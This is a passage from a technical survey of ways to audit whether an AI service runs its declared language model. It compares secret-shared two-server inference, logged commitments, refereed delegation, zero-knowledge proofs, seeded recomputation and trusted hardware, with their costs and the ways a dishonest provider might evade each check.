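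A more serious problem is that secret sharing hides the tokens but not their positions, so a server can compute some positions properly and skip the rest. With a 128-token prompt and three test tokens, a server that skips half the positions passes the test 12% of the time. If it tampers only with the last position, it passes 98% of the time. Tampering there saves little work, but the last position usually determines the next word of the answer. Pal and colleagues advise against using this protocol on its own with secret sharing.

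Their second protocol therefore tests the real tokens too. The client picks one of 100 noise patterns and mixes it into the numbers that represent each token of its prompt. A small predictor, trained beforehand, then predicts the pattern from the model's output at every position. If a server skipped a position, the predictor should have only a 1 in 100 chance of identifying the pattern there.

On the small model Llama-3.2-1B, the predictor was about 99% accurate, and the noise did not make the model worse at predicting text. But the client accepts only if the predictor is right at every position. If its errors are independent, an honest server passes with probability $0.99^{128}$, or about 28%, on a 128-token prompt. The client would have to tolerate some errors, which would let a dishonest server skip more positions.

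The 1-in-100 figure also assumes that a dishonest server has to guess the noise. The servers can compute on the noise without seeing it, so a provider might train a small network that carries the noise from input to output and use that network at the skipped positions. Pal and colleagues' security argument doesn't cover this attack.

The speed of the second protocol was measured with SIGMA, a two-party system based on function secret sharing, and compared with that of zkLLM, which produces a cryptographic proof of the computation. The model was Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion parameters.

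| Length of answer | Two parties with hidden tests | zkLLM | Client's check, two parties | Client's check, zkLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 22 s | 6 min | 0.17 s | 1.2 s |
| 10 tokens | 3.8 min | 65 min | 1.9 s | 12 s |
| 100 tokens | 38 min | 10 h | 18 s | 2 min |

The two-party version is about 16 times as fast, but its guarantee is weaker. A zkLLM proof doesn't depend on whether anyone colludes, whereas the hidden tests fail if both servers pool their secrets, because the servers can then find the test tokens. Pal and colleagues point out that the tests still work if both servers are dishonest but don't pool their secrets, a case that tags alone don't cover. Tests and tags could therefore complement each other.

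### An answer the user already has

Sometimes a customer becomes suspicious only after reading the answer. The customer cannot then get a tag for that answer, because the servers compute the tag together with the answer, using a key that the client must encrypt beforehand.

The customer could send the same prompt through the two-server service later, but that would only show what the declared model does now, not which model wrote the first answer. If the new answer is different, the cause may only be random sampling. If it is the same, a cheaper model might have given that answer too. Recomputation with a fixed random seed can narrow this gap, but only if the provider fixed the seed before it first answered.

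Guo and colleagues solve the timing problem by making the provider commit to a record of every answer. While the model runs, the server logs the scores or choices behind each token and sends the user a hash of the log along with the answer. The provider therefore has to fix the log before it knows whether the auditor will demand a proof that the answer and the log are consistent with the model it committed to. Even for the largest open models, the log takes up about a kilobyte per token, and the provider can delete it after an agreed period. Logging slowed the service by at most 1%.

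A two-server protocol could produce the later proof. The provider would share the weights and the log between the two servers, which would rerun the model along the logged choices and compute how far the logged scores are from those of the committed model. The auditor would hold the key to the tag on that distance. Guo and colleagues don't propose this, but it would let the provider answer requests on its usual machines and use the slow two-server computation only for audited ones. The auditor would have to keep changing accounts, because a provider that recognized the auditor could treat its later requests with special care.

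### When the declared service switches between models

An answer from another model has so far counted as substitution, but some services declare that they will switch models for certain requests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer requests that its classifiers flagged as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). Anthropic said that it would tell users whenever this happened and that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch.

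Suppose that in the single-weight model, Fable has the weight 7 and Opus has the weight 5. For the request 6, Fable returns 42 and Opus returns 30. If the classifier flags the request, 30 is the correct answer and 42 violates the declared rule. An auditor can't tell which answer is right without checking the classifier.

The rule also changes over time. After Anthropic suspended and then restored access to Fable 5, it said that a new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. By the autumn, according to Anthropic's help page, flagged biology requests went to Opus 5, while flagged cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had updated the biology classifier on its own platforms on 6 August and was due to update it later on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so the same model name could have different rules on different platforms.

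An auditor who uses the API may not see what app users see. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API by default returns a refusal instead of switching models. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, publishes testing software that requires the tester to name the fallback models. With the default settings, the tester records a refusal where an app user would get an answer from Opus.

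The right model can still give worse answers because of the settings or software around it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in March and April 2026 to three changes in its coding product. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a new instruction in the system prompt limited the length of answers. Neither an audit of the API, which was unaffected, nor a check of the weights would have found anything wrong.

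The provider therefore has to commit to more than one set of weights, and the check has to cover every step that affects the answer.

| Part of the service | What the provider commits to | What the check has to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | its weights and thresholds | it ran on everything the model read, including files and search results |
| Router | which model answers each type of flagged request | the selected model answered, and the label names it |
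| Models | the weights of every model, including fallbacks | the answer came from those weights |
| Prompt and context | the system prompt and the rules for keeping or deleting earlier text | the model received the text these rules produce |
| Settings | reasoning effort and decoding settings | the run used them |
| Filters | rules that block or weaken an answer | any refusal or limit followed these rules |

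Each commitment needs a version number, a start date and a list of the platforms it covers.

The unannounced limits on Fable 5's help with AI research show why filters belong in the table. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had disclosed the limits in a 319-page document and estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, an auditor would need to check about 10,000 random requests for a 95% chance of finding at least one that was affected. An auditor who sent requests about AI development would find one much sooner, but only an auditor who already suspected that topic would choose those requests.

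If the servers can't read the request, the classifier has to run on shares as well. Its result is a hidden number $c$, which is 1 for a flagged request. The servers could reveal $c$ and run only the selected model, but they would then learn that the request looked dangerous. To keep $c$ secret, they would have to run both models and compute

$$c \cdot y_{Opus} + (1 - c) \cdot y_{Fable},$$

so every request would cost as much as two. The client would also need $c$, with its own tag, to know which model answered.

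This privacy conflicts with another of Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that span many requests. If the servers held only shares, neither could read the stored requests on its own. A provider with such a policy would have to drop it or run its attack detection on shares too. If the provider insisted on reading the traffic, an auditor could no longer hide its test questions.

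A provider may also want to keep the classifier secret, since an attacker could evade it more easily after studying it. As with secret weights, a commitment then doesn't prove that the classifier flags only what the provider says it flags. A classifier that sent 40% of sessions to the cheaper model would pass every cryptographic check. The two servers could expose this by adding up their shares of $c$ over all requests and revealing only the total, as Firefox's servers do with browser statistics. They could also publish the number of requests they handled. If the provider billed its customers for more requests than that, some requests bypassed the two servers.

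## What two-server inference costs for large models

Running a model on shares takes far more time and communication than running it normally. The overhead depends on the model's size, the distance between the servers and whether the protocol protects against a malicious server. An audit needs that protection, but most published speeds, including those measured for models with seven billion parameters or more, come from semi-honest protocols, which have no tags.

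Each request has a preparation phase, in which the servers receive their one-time keys and random numbers, and an online phase, in which they compute the answer. Papers often emphasise the online time, which can be a tenth of the total.

### Protocols that detect a cheating server

The table covers only protocols secure against one malicious server. BERT-Base has 110 million parameters, and GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 124 million. Each has less than 0.2% as many parameters as Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

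| System | Servers | Model and input | Network | Preparation | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark-type protocol (modelled) | 2 and a dealer | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | 8 gigabits/s, 0.05 ms | 38 s, 38 GB | 6 s |
| Mosformer | 3 | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | 1 gigabit/s, 0.5 ms | 548 s, 67 GB | 59 s, 4.6 GB |
| Mosformer | 3 | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | 0.4 gigabits/s, 4 ms | 1,339 s, 67 GB | 143 s, 4.6 GB |
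| Mosformer | 3 | GPT-2, 64 tokens | 1 gigabit/s, 0.5 ms | 274 s, 34 GB | 39 s, 3.1 GB |

The Shark figures are estimates from a performance model that Xue and colleagues built for protocols of this type, not measurements. The estimates are for GPUs and a fast network, while Mosformer ran on ordinary 16-core processors, so the table doesn't show which design is better. LightShark should be faster than Shark on the same machines, since Zeng and colleagues measured it at 1.49 to 2.69 times Shark's speed.

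*Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a third server to avoid the dealer. Each server prepares comparison keys for the other two, which test the keys before using them. The third server also makes it easier to catch changes to shares. Suppose numbers wrap around at 100 and the secret 37 has the shares 82, 20 and 35. Server 0 holds 82 and 20, server 1 holds 20 and 35, and server 2 holds 35 and 82. If server 0 reports its 20 as 21, server 1's copy exposes the change.

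Multiplication also becomes easier. The product of two shared secrets is a sum of nine smaller products, and for each one, some server holds both of the shares needed to compute it. The servers can therefore multiply without Beaver triples, though they still need checks in case one of them sends a wrong sum.

In return, the client has to trust more pairs of companies not to collude. Any two of the three servers together hold all the shares, so three pairs could read the request, compared with one in a two-server protocol.

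Cheng and colleagues also ran their system without the checks against malicious servers. On BERT-Base, this cut the online phase from 59 seconds to 20 and the data the servers exchanged from 4.6 GB to 1.15 GB. The preparation phase still took 323 seconds. They conclude that running modern large language models cryptographically "remains impractical at present".

### Measured runs with billions of parameters

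The largest recent runs use GPUs and assume semi-honest servers. *FuseFSS* presents a two-server system that speeds up steps such as softmax and GELU. Its tests used two GPUs, one per server, without a long-distance network between them. The times below exclude the time to deliver the keys.

| Model | Input | Online time | Key generation | Key material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 128 tokens | 1.1 s | 1.1 s | 14 GB |
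| GPT-2 | 128 tokens | 1.1 s | 1.0 s | 12 GB |
| Llama-7B | 64 tokens | 8.9 s | 5.1 s | 134 GB |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 tokens | 10.6 s | 6.6 s | 160 GB |

The nine seconds for a seven-billion-parameter model excludes delivering the keys, which would take more than two minutes at one gigabyte per second. Each reported time also covers only one pass through the model, which yields one new token. An answer of 100 tokens needs about 100 passes if the servers generate it from scratch, so Pal and colleagues measured 38 minutes for an answer of that length.

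Longer inputs further increase the running time and the data exchanged. When the input to BERT-Base grew from 256 to 512 tokens, the online time rose from 2.2 to 5.3 seconds and the data exchanged from 2.2 to 6.3 GB. Both more than doubled because attention compares every token with every other. Requests to current services often contain thousands of tokens.

Tags would make the key material even larger. Xue and colleagues put it at up to 563 GB per request for the models they studied. That is 2.2 times the 256 GB they give for a semi-honest run of Llama-2-7B, and the ratio for BERT-Base is the same.

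### Where the time and data go

**Nonlinear functions** take little work in ordinary inference but a great deal on shares. In BERT-Base, a 128-token input requires about 4.7 million GELU evaluations (12 layers, with 3,072 values per token in each), and each needs its own comparison keys. Softmax, GELU, normalisation and rounding took 56% of the online time in Sigma, the system that *FuseFSS* improves on. *FuseFSS* cuts this to 42%, so matrix products now take up most of the online time.

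Key material is slow to prepare mainly because it has to be sent over a network. In Cheng and colleagues' test, the whole preparation phase took 548 seconds on a one-gigabit connection, and sending 67 GB at that speed takes about 539. The phase took 109 seconds on a connection five times as fast, so faster processors would hardly have helped. In Xue and colleagues' model of a Shark-type protocol, key delivery accounts for 86% of the total time.

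Reusing the keys would save time, but it would give two values the same mask, and the servers could then subtract one masked value from the other to learn the difference between the secrets.

Communication rounds matter most when the servers are far apart. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) compared semi-honest systems under the same conditions. At a bandwidth of one gigabyte per second, Sigma's online phase on BERT-Base took 2.3 seconds when a round trip (a message and its reply) took 0.02 milliseconds, and 34 seconds when a round trip took 70 milliseconds. The difference corresponds to about 450 round trips, during which the processors are mostly idle.

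Putting the servers in one building would avoid this delay but make collusion harder to rule out, so Huang and colleagues treat the long-distance network as the realistic case.

One tag doubles the size of every shared value, and three tags quadruple it. In Xue and colleagues' format, each server stores 32 bytes per value instead of 8. Every matrix product has to run once on the values and once on each set of tags. In their model of BERT-Base, these extra runs and the slower arithmetic modulo a prime raise the time for matrix products from 0.52 to 2.60 seconds.

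Tags also add rounds, since the servers have to check each masked value before the next step uses it. A protocol with 400 rounds could need almost 800. For Xue and colleagues' own design, with a 70-millisecond round trip, the estimate is 90 seconds with the checks and 50 seconds without them.

The weights also take more memory. At 32 bytes per weight, each server would need 2.24 terabytes to hold a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 140 gigabytes for an ordinary copy with 16-bit weights.

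### A budget for checking

Suppose, for illustration, that a secure request takes 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one. If a service answers a million requests a day and also runs 0.1% of them through the secure protocol, those 1,000 checks take as much computation as the million ordinary requests, doubling the total.

*FuseFSS* reports that BumbleBee, a semi-honest two-party system, took 289.84 seconds to run BERT with 128 tokens, while an ordinary run took 3.29 seconds. At that ratio of 88, 1,000 checks would add only 8.8% to the day's computation.

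That measured multiplier is almost certainly too low. The secure run used CPUs and the ordinary run used a GPU, so the ratio compares waiting times on different hardware. The ordinary run's 3.29 seconds were also probably almost all start-up work. According to Huang and colleagues, BERT-Base needs about 22 billion arithmetic operations for 128 tokens, which a GPU sustaining 10 trillion operations per second would finish in 2.2 milliseconds.

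A more realistic estimate uses 2.2 milliseconds for the ordinary run. The semi-honest system in *FuseFSS* keeps two GPUs busy for about 1.15 seconds, or roughly 1,000 times as much GPU time as the ordinary run. In Xue and colleagues' model, a malicious-secure protocol takes 6.3 seconds after key delivery, or about 5,700 times as much GPU time if it runs on two GPUs.

| Multiplier | Extra computation if 0.1% of requests are checked | 300 checks in a million requests | 300 checks in a billion requests |
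|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (illustrative) | 100% | 30% | 0.03% |
| 88 (measured, semi-honest) | 8.8% | 2.6% | 0.003% |
| 5,700 (estimated, malicious) | 570% | 171% | 0.17% |

It is better to budget for a fixed number of checks than a fixed percentage, because 300 random checks would probably expose a provider that substitutes another model in 1% of requests, whatever the size of the service. For a service with a billion requests a day, those checks add less than 0.2% to one day's computation, even at the highest multiplier in the table.

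The auditor also has to pay for moving the keys. Huang and colleagues use an Amazon price of two cents per gigabyte. At that price, the 38 GB for a tagged BERT-Base request costs about 75 cents to transfer, and the 563 GB for a larger model costs about $11. Three hundred checks of the larger model would cost roughly $3,400 in transfer fees and take about two days at one gigabyte per second.

### What an auditor could afford now

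Two-server inference is fast enough for decision trees and small classifiers that a hospital could use it for every patient. Li and Zhang's protocol took about two seconds to answer a request to a small decision tree for heart disease. ResNet-20, an image classifier with 270,000 parameters, took about seven seconds in Huang and colleagues' semi-honest test with distant servers. Cheng and colleagues' protocol, which protects against a malicious server, ran the much larger ResNet-50 in 11 seconds online.

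Occasional checks of a language model with a few billion parameters also look practical if nobody is waiting for the result. They suit the arrangement in which the provider logs its ordinary answers and later proves that a few of them came from the committed model. The servers already have shares of every token in a logged answer, so they can process the whole answer in one pass instead of generating it token by token. Checking a 100-token answer would then take about as much computing work as the single passes in the tables. This is an estimate, because nobody has yet published measurements of such a check with tags on a model of this size.

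Sending all live traffic through the protocol is not feasible even for BERT-Base. With distant servers and a bandwidth of one gigabyte per second, the better of the two semi-honest protocols that Huang and colleagues tested handled 0.14 requests per second, including preparation, and only by processing 128 requests together. At that rate, one pair of servers could answer about 12,000 requests a day, so a service with a million daily requests would need more than 80 pairs, before adding any tags. Live traffic is far less feasible for a 70-billion-parameter chat model, which has to handle thousands of tokens of context and show its answer as the user watches.

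## Verification with a referee, proofs, recomputation or trusted hardware

Inference on shares is slow because the servers compute with numbers they can't read. But a company that pays for Llama-3-70B-Instruct doesn't need to hide the weights, which anyone can download, and it may not mind if the host reads its requests. Two servers can then run the model normally, and the client can compare their answers. If the answers differ, a referee works out which server is wrong without running the whole model. Cryptographers call this refereed delegation.

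### Finding the disputed step

If two computations start in the same state but end in different ones, there must be a step where they go from agreeing to disagreeing. Each server hashes its state, meaning all its intermediate results, after every step. Suppose the model runs in 1,024 steps and server 1 gets step 700 wrong. The referee first compares the two servers' hashes from the midpoint, after step 512. The hashes match, so the referee searches the second half next.

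| Round | Compare the states after step | Hashes | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | same | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | different | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | same | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | different | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | same | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | same | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | same | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | different | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | same | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | same | 700 |

Each round halves the range of steps in dispute, so ten rounds reduce 1,024 steps to one, and 20 rounds are enough for a million. If the servers first disagree at step 700, they agree on the state before it, so the referee performs that step itself and rejects the server whose result is wrong.

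The referee also needs the correct weight for the step, which it gets from the commitment to the declared model. Suppose step 700 should multiply 6 by the declared weight, 7, but server 1 used 5 and got 30. Server 0 can open the commitment to 7, but server 1 can't open it to 5. Refereed delegation therefore catches a substituted model as well as a miscalculation, as long as one server runs the declared model.

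*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, by Pranay Anchuri and colleagues, applies this search to single neurons. A neuron takes its inputs from many others, so two servers could agree on one neuron's value and still differ on an earlier value that affects later neurons. Each server therefore commits to every neuron's value together with a hash of all the values before it. If two entries match, all the values before them match too. For a run with 50 million values, the size the paper uses for Llama-2-7B, the search takes 26 rounds, after which the referee recomputes one neuron.

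*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) is a version for training and inference that needs fewer rounds. The servers send whole lists of hashes at once, and the referee looks for the first difference. This narrows the dispute to one training or inference step and then to one operator, such as a matrix multiplication. If the servers disagree about which operator belongs there, the referee looks it up in the model's structure. If they disagree about a weight, the referee checks a short proof against the commitment. The referee has to compute the operator itself only if the servers agree on the inputs and disagree on the output, and this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources the whole model needs.

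### What one honest server guarantees

If at least one server is honest, refereed delegation gives the client the correct answer and shows which server cheated. In the same situation, a tag only lets the client reject the wrong answer.

If both servers cheat without coordinating, the tag protects better than a referee, because errors that don't match make the check fail. A referee can accept a wrong answer. For example, if server 1 gets step 700 wrong and server 0 makes its first error at step 900, the search again ends at step 700. Server 0 is right at that step, so the referee accepts its final answer, which is also wrong. And if two hosts independently use the same eight-bit copy of the model to save money, their answers match and no dispute begins.

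One of the servers therefore has to run the declared model, even if the two don't collude. Arun and colleagues list this among the remaining practical problems, since two providers that rent the same data centre could suffer the same fault.

Each server already sees the request and the weights, so collusion has no effect on privacy. The method therefore can't be used for the hospital's patient records, or for most secret models, whose owners would have to hand their weights to another company. If the weights are published, an auditor could run the second server itself, so it would know that one server is honest. It would need to run the model only for the requests it wants to check, whereas an auditor who runs half of a tagged computation has to take part in every request.

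### Why honest servers disagree

The referee treats any difference between the servers' hashes as cheating by one of them. But honest servers often get slightly different numbers, because rounding errors depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the processor adds 4 + 4 first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Two GPUs that split up a long sum differently can therefore disagree, and a referee who repeated the sum in one order would blame an honest server for cheating.

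The effect is common in practice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab that sent the same request to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,000 times. The model always took the most probable token, yet it produced 80 different answers.

Arun and colleagues solve the problem with RepOps, a software library that fixes the order of the additions. In a matrix multiplication, RepOps can still compute different entries of the result in parallel, but it adds the terms of each entry one after another. On A100 GPUs, this made inference 58% slower for a Llama model with one billion parameters and 98% slower for one with eight billion.

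With two servers, the larger model therefore takes about four times as much computing as one ordinary run, far less than the estimated factor of 5,700 for tagged computation on BERT-Base. However, RepOps works only with 32-bit numbers and on a single GPU. At that precision, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 280 gigabytes, so it would not fit on the largest GPU in the tests, which has 80 gigabytes. Services also usually run at 16 bits or fewer, so the overhead compared with normal serving would be higher.

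### Comparing the quality of two models

An auditor might care less about which model a host runs than about whether it is as good as the declared one. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) study how two competing provers, one of them honest, can help someone choose the more accurate of two models. In their example, the models predict how proteins interact, and checking a single prediction takes an expensive laboratory experiment.

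The learner picks proteins at random, and both provers report the two models' predictions and the experimental results. If the reports differ anywhere, the learner checks one disputed value itself, which takes at most one experiment, and then believes the prover who was right about it.

The number of proteins depends on how much worse than the better model the chosen one may be. If its error rate may be up to $1 + \varepsilon$ times the better model's, plus $\eta$, the learner draws about

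$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\cdot\frac{1}{\eta}$$

proteins. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, this is about 10,000 proteins, of which the provers test about 100 in the laboratory. Without the allowance $\eta$, the two models might differ on only a handful of inputs among astronomically many. Canetti and colleagues show that the provers may then need exponential time, even if they can read both models' code.

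This kind of protocol cannot show which model the provider serves, because two different models can have the same error rate. It could support the weaker claim that the served model is at least as accurate as the declared one, but only for tasks with a correct answer that someone can look up or measure.

### Proofs from a single provider

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for a second server. The provider runs the model and produces a short proof that the committed weights give this answer for the request. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. The provider can't pass the check with another model, even if it colludes with others, so for an outside auditor this is the strongest evidence about a single answer.

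The drawback is that proofs take a long time to produce. On a consumer GPU, Anchuri and colleagues measured 388 seconds for zkLLM to prove one pass through Llama-2-7B, and Pal and colleagues give a similar figure of six minutes. Karvonen and colleagues cite 803 seconds for the 13-billion-parameter version, and 2,646 seconds per token for the 7-billion-parameter model with zkTorch, a more general system. At 803 seconds per token, proving a 2,000-token answer one token at a time would take more than 18 days, but an audit would take less time because a provider could prove the finished answer in one pass over the whole text.

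*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) and *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) present newer proof systems for language models, so zkLLM's times may no longer be the best. But proofs would have to become thousands of times faster before a provider could attach one to every chat message.

Guo and colleagues also point out that zkLLM and similar systems are limited to whole-number arithmetic. As with computation on shares, the provider has to declare the whole-number version of its model or show that it behaves like the one customers use.

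### Spot checks on the computation

Anchuri and colleagues save most of the proving time by checking only a small part of the computation. The provider commits to every neuron's value and sends the client the answer. The client then picks a random path through the network, from an output neuron back to the input. At each neuron on the path, the provider reveals the neuron's value, its inputs and the committed weights, and the client checks that

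$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}a_i\Big),$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's value, $a_i$ are its inputs, $w_{ij}$ are the weights and $\phi$ is a function such as ReLU.

Suppose the declared weights are 3 and 2, but the provider uses 5 and 2. For the request (1, 2), it reports 9. The client calculates 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 and rejects the answer.

The client follows a whole path because a neuron chosen at random might come from an early layer, where similar models differ little. The average difference between the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B grew from 0.013 in the earliest part of the network to 0.267 in the last.

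For Llama-2-7B, committing to the values took 5.8 milliseconds and the client's check took 12.4 milliseconds. The proof is 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

The guarantee is much weaker. Anchuri and colleagues' formal argument covers only a provider that runs a different model and reports that model's values truthfully. They also tried several ways of forging values, and none passed on the millions of paths they checked, but this doesn't exclude a better forgery. If a provider changes one neuron in a layer of 4,096 and computes everything else correctly, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of including that neuron. The client would need to check about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of noticing, which would take roughly 42 gigabytes of proofs if each path had its own.

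The method also hasn't been shown to catch an eight-bit copy of the model, which is perhaps the most tempting substitute. Anchuri and colleagues leave compressed models to future work and warn that rounding errors could hide cheating. Every proof reveals some of the weights, so the method suits published models better than secret ones.

The auditor has to choose the path itself, after the provider has committed. If the provider could derive the path from its own commitment, it could keep changing the commitment until it got a harmless path. Anyone reading the auditor's report must therefore trust that the auditor chose at random.

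### Proving a distance on a few requests

In Guo and colleagues' system, the provider proves to the auditor how far the probabilities behind its logged token choices are from those of a full-precision run of the committed model. The provider doesn't have to prove an exact match.

Guo and colleagues measure this with the total variation distance, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The following table shows how often the distance exceeded 0.1 when the declared model was Llama-3-70B.

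| What the provider ran | Share of steps with a distance above 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Declared model at 16 bits | 0.017% |
| Declared model at 8 bits | 1.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11% |

The auditor flags an answer if it contains too many such steps. Guo and colleagues estimate that fewer than one honest answer in 100,000 would be flagged. They had only a few thousand answers to test, so the estimate depends on a statistical model of rare events.

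They suggest auditing 3,000 requests a day and raising an alarm if at least four fail. An honest provider would trigger the alarm less than once in ten million days. If the check catches 1% of bad answers, a provider that cheats on 10% of requests would trigger it on at least 30% of days and have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of lasting a month without an alarm.

Guo and colleagues' prototype runs the proving step inside an Intel TDX enclave, a protected area of an ordinary processor, although they describe the system as working without trusted hardware. Proving there takes 400 to 900 times as long as normal inference on a GPU. For a service that handles a billion requests a day, 3,000 such audits would equal less than 0.3% of the day's total running time. The design would also work with zero-knowledge proofs, which would remove the need to trust Intel, but the measured times don't apply to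 that version.

### Recomputing tokens from a shared seed

If the auditor has the weights, it can rerun the model itself. Random sampling makes this difficult, because even an honest rerun usually produces different text. Karvonen and colleagues remove most of the randomness by having the provider and the auditor use the same seed, a number from which a computer generates its random choices.

Many services pick a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. Suppose the model gives "cat" a score of 2.0 and "dog" a score of 1.5, and the seed produces noise of 0.1 for "cat" and 0.9 for "dog". The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the service should answer "dog". A compressed copy might give scores of 2.2 and 1.2, which bring the totals to 2.3 and 2.1, so it answers "cat". The auditor, who knows the seed, sees that "cat" is 0.3 behind "dog" in the original model's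 totals.

Ordinary rounding errors change which token is chosen only when two totals are almost equal. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between provider and auditor, and where they didn't, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. The auditor averages the gaps between totals over many tokens and flags the provider if the average is too large.

Karvonen and colleagues measure accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With at most 1% false alarms, the AUC for detecting weights compressed to four bits was above 0.999 within 300 tokens (a few paragraphs). Detecting a smaller change, storing only the model's working memory at eight bits, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

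The check takes little compute because the auditor feeds the finished answer through the model in one pass, which processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating the answer did. The provider does no extra work. The check is also hard to cheat. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a compressed model until its tokens looked as probable, on average, as those of the genuine model. This defeated a test based only on probabilities, but not the seeded comparison.

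Differences between honest deployments remain a problem. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, running the same weights with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, another widely used program, caused gaps about as large as compressing the working memory did. Karvonen and colleagues let the user decide whether to tolerate such a difference. If the provider declares its software and hardware, the auditor can match them and set a stricter threshold.

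The provider also has to explain how its sampler uses the seed and let clients set it. If only auditors set seeds, the provider can recognise their requests, so ordinary client software should set one for every request. At temperature 0, the auditor doesn't need a seed, but a dishonest provider could run the declared model only for requests at that temperature.

Karvonen and colleagues offer another version for providers that can't share seeds. The provider sends a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values along with the answer, and two tokens are enough to detect four-bit compression. But the fingerprint shows only that the declared model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A provider could write the answer with a cheaper model, then pass it through the declared model once to make the fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this extra pass would cancel the savings,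 but by their own figures it costs a third to a fifth as much as writing the text, so the provider could still save money.

LambdaClass and the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems have developed CommitLLM, a similar approach for published models. The provider keeps its normal GPU setup and commits to its work so that an auditor can check it later.

### A client that checks every multiplication

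Recomputation requires a machine that can run the model, and *Maverick* is designed for clients without one. The server multiplies the large weight matrices by vectors, which is most of the work of generating an answer, and the client checks the results.

A standard way to check such a product is Freivalds' method, in which the client prepares a secret summary of the matrix. For example, let the weights be

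$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

with numbers that wrap around at 101. The client picks the secret numbers 13 and 5. It multiplies the first row of $W$ by 13 and the second by 5, adds them, and keeps the result, (44, 46). For the vector (1, 2), an honest server returns (7, 9). The client compares

$$13 \times 7 + 5 \times 9 = 136 \quad\text{with}\quad 44 \times 1 + 46 \times 2 = 136.$$

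They match, so it accepts. If the server returns (9, 9) instead, the left side becomes 162 and the client rejects.

The secret numbers serve the same purpose as the MAC key $A$, but the client calculates the summary from the published weights, so the check also catches a server that uses other weights. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the client needs about 8,000 multiplications instead of 17 million. The summary is also far smaller than the model. Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026) report in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* that their protocol's client needs 179 megabytes of storage for Llama 2-70B instead of 140 gigabytes.

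With *Maverick*, clients generated tokens with Qwen3-32B 81 to 270 times faster than they could locally. Local generation was slow because the model didn't fit in the clients' memory and had to be read repeatedly from disk, which inflates the speedup. The network limits the speed when the context is short. Still, clients could also use a Llama 4 model about 12 times the size of Qwen3-32B, which would have been unusable on their own machines.

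An auditor could use such a system to check its own requests exactly, without a second server. As with tags, the check convinces only the client that holds the secret numbers, and it doesn't cover customers who use the ordinary API.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

With trusted hardware, the client checks a signed statement about the software instead of checking the computation. The processor contains a private key certified by its manufacturer. It loads the serving program into a protected area that the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or change, hashes the program and signs the hash. The signed hash is called an attestation. The client checks the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the program it expects.

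To tie the report to the declared model, the program has to hash the weights as it loads them and stop if they don't match the published commitment. To tie the report to live traffic, the program creates an encryption key, which the processor includes in the signed report. Only the attested program can read a request encrypted with this key, so the provider can't show the report from one machine and answer the request from another.

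Tinfoil (2026) describes such a service. The company publishes a commitment to the weights, ties it to the server that runs the model and lets the customer's software verify it on each request. This covers all of the customer's traffic, as long as the software refuses connections that fail the check. An outside auditor can verify the same signed reports without holding any secret.

Trusted hardware runs at close to the speed of normal serving. Cai and colleagues measured a throughput loss of less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. Guo and colleagues cite a higher figure, about 20%, for Nvidia's H100. Both are far below the overhead of a cryptographic proof, which is why Cai and colleagues recommend trusted hardware. But a provider whose chips lack this feature would have to replace them, and Guo and colleagues list Google's TPUs and Amazon's Inferentia among the hardware that would need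 costly redesign.

Everyone who relies on an attestation report has to trust the hardware manufacturer. If the manufacturer signed a false certificate or lost control of its signing keys, the reports would be worthless. The machine must also be physically secure, but in hosted AI it is usually in a building that the provider being audited owns or rents. If the provider extracted the processor's key, for example by tapping the connection between the processor and its memory, it could sign reports for programs it never ran. Using an independent data centre operator would reduce this risk, but the auditor would then have to trust that operator.

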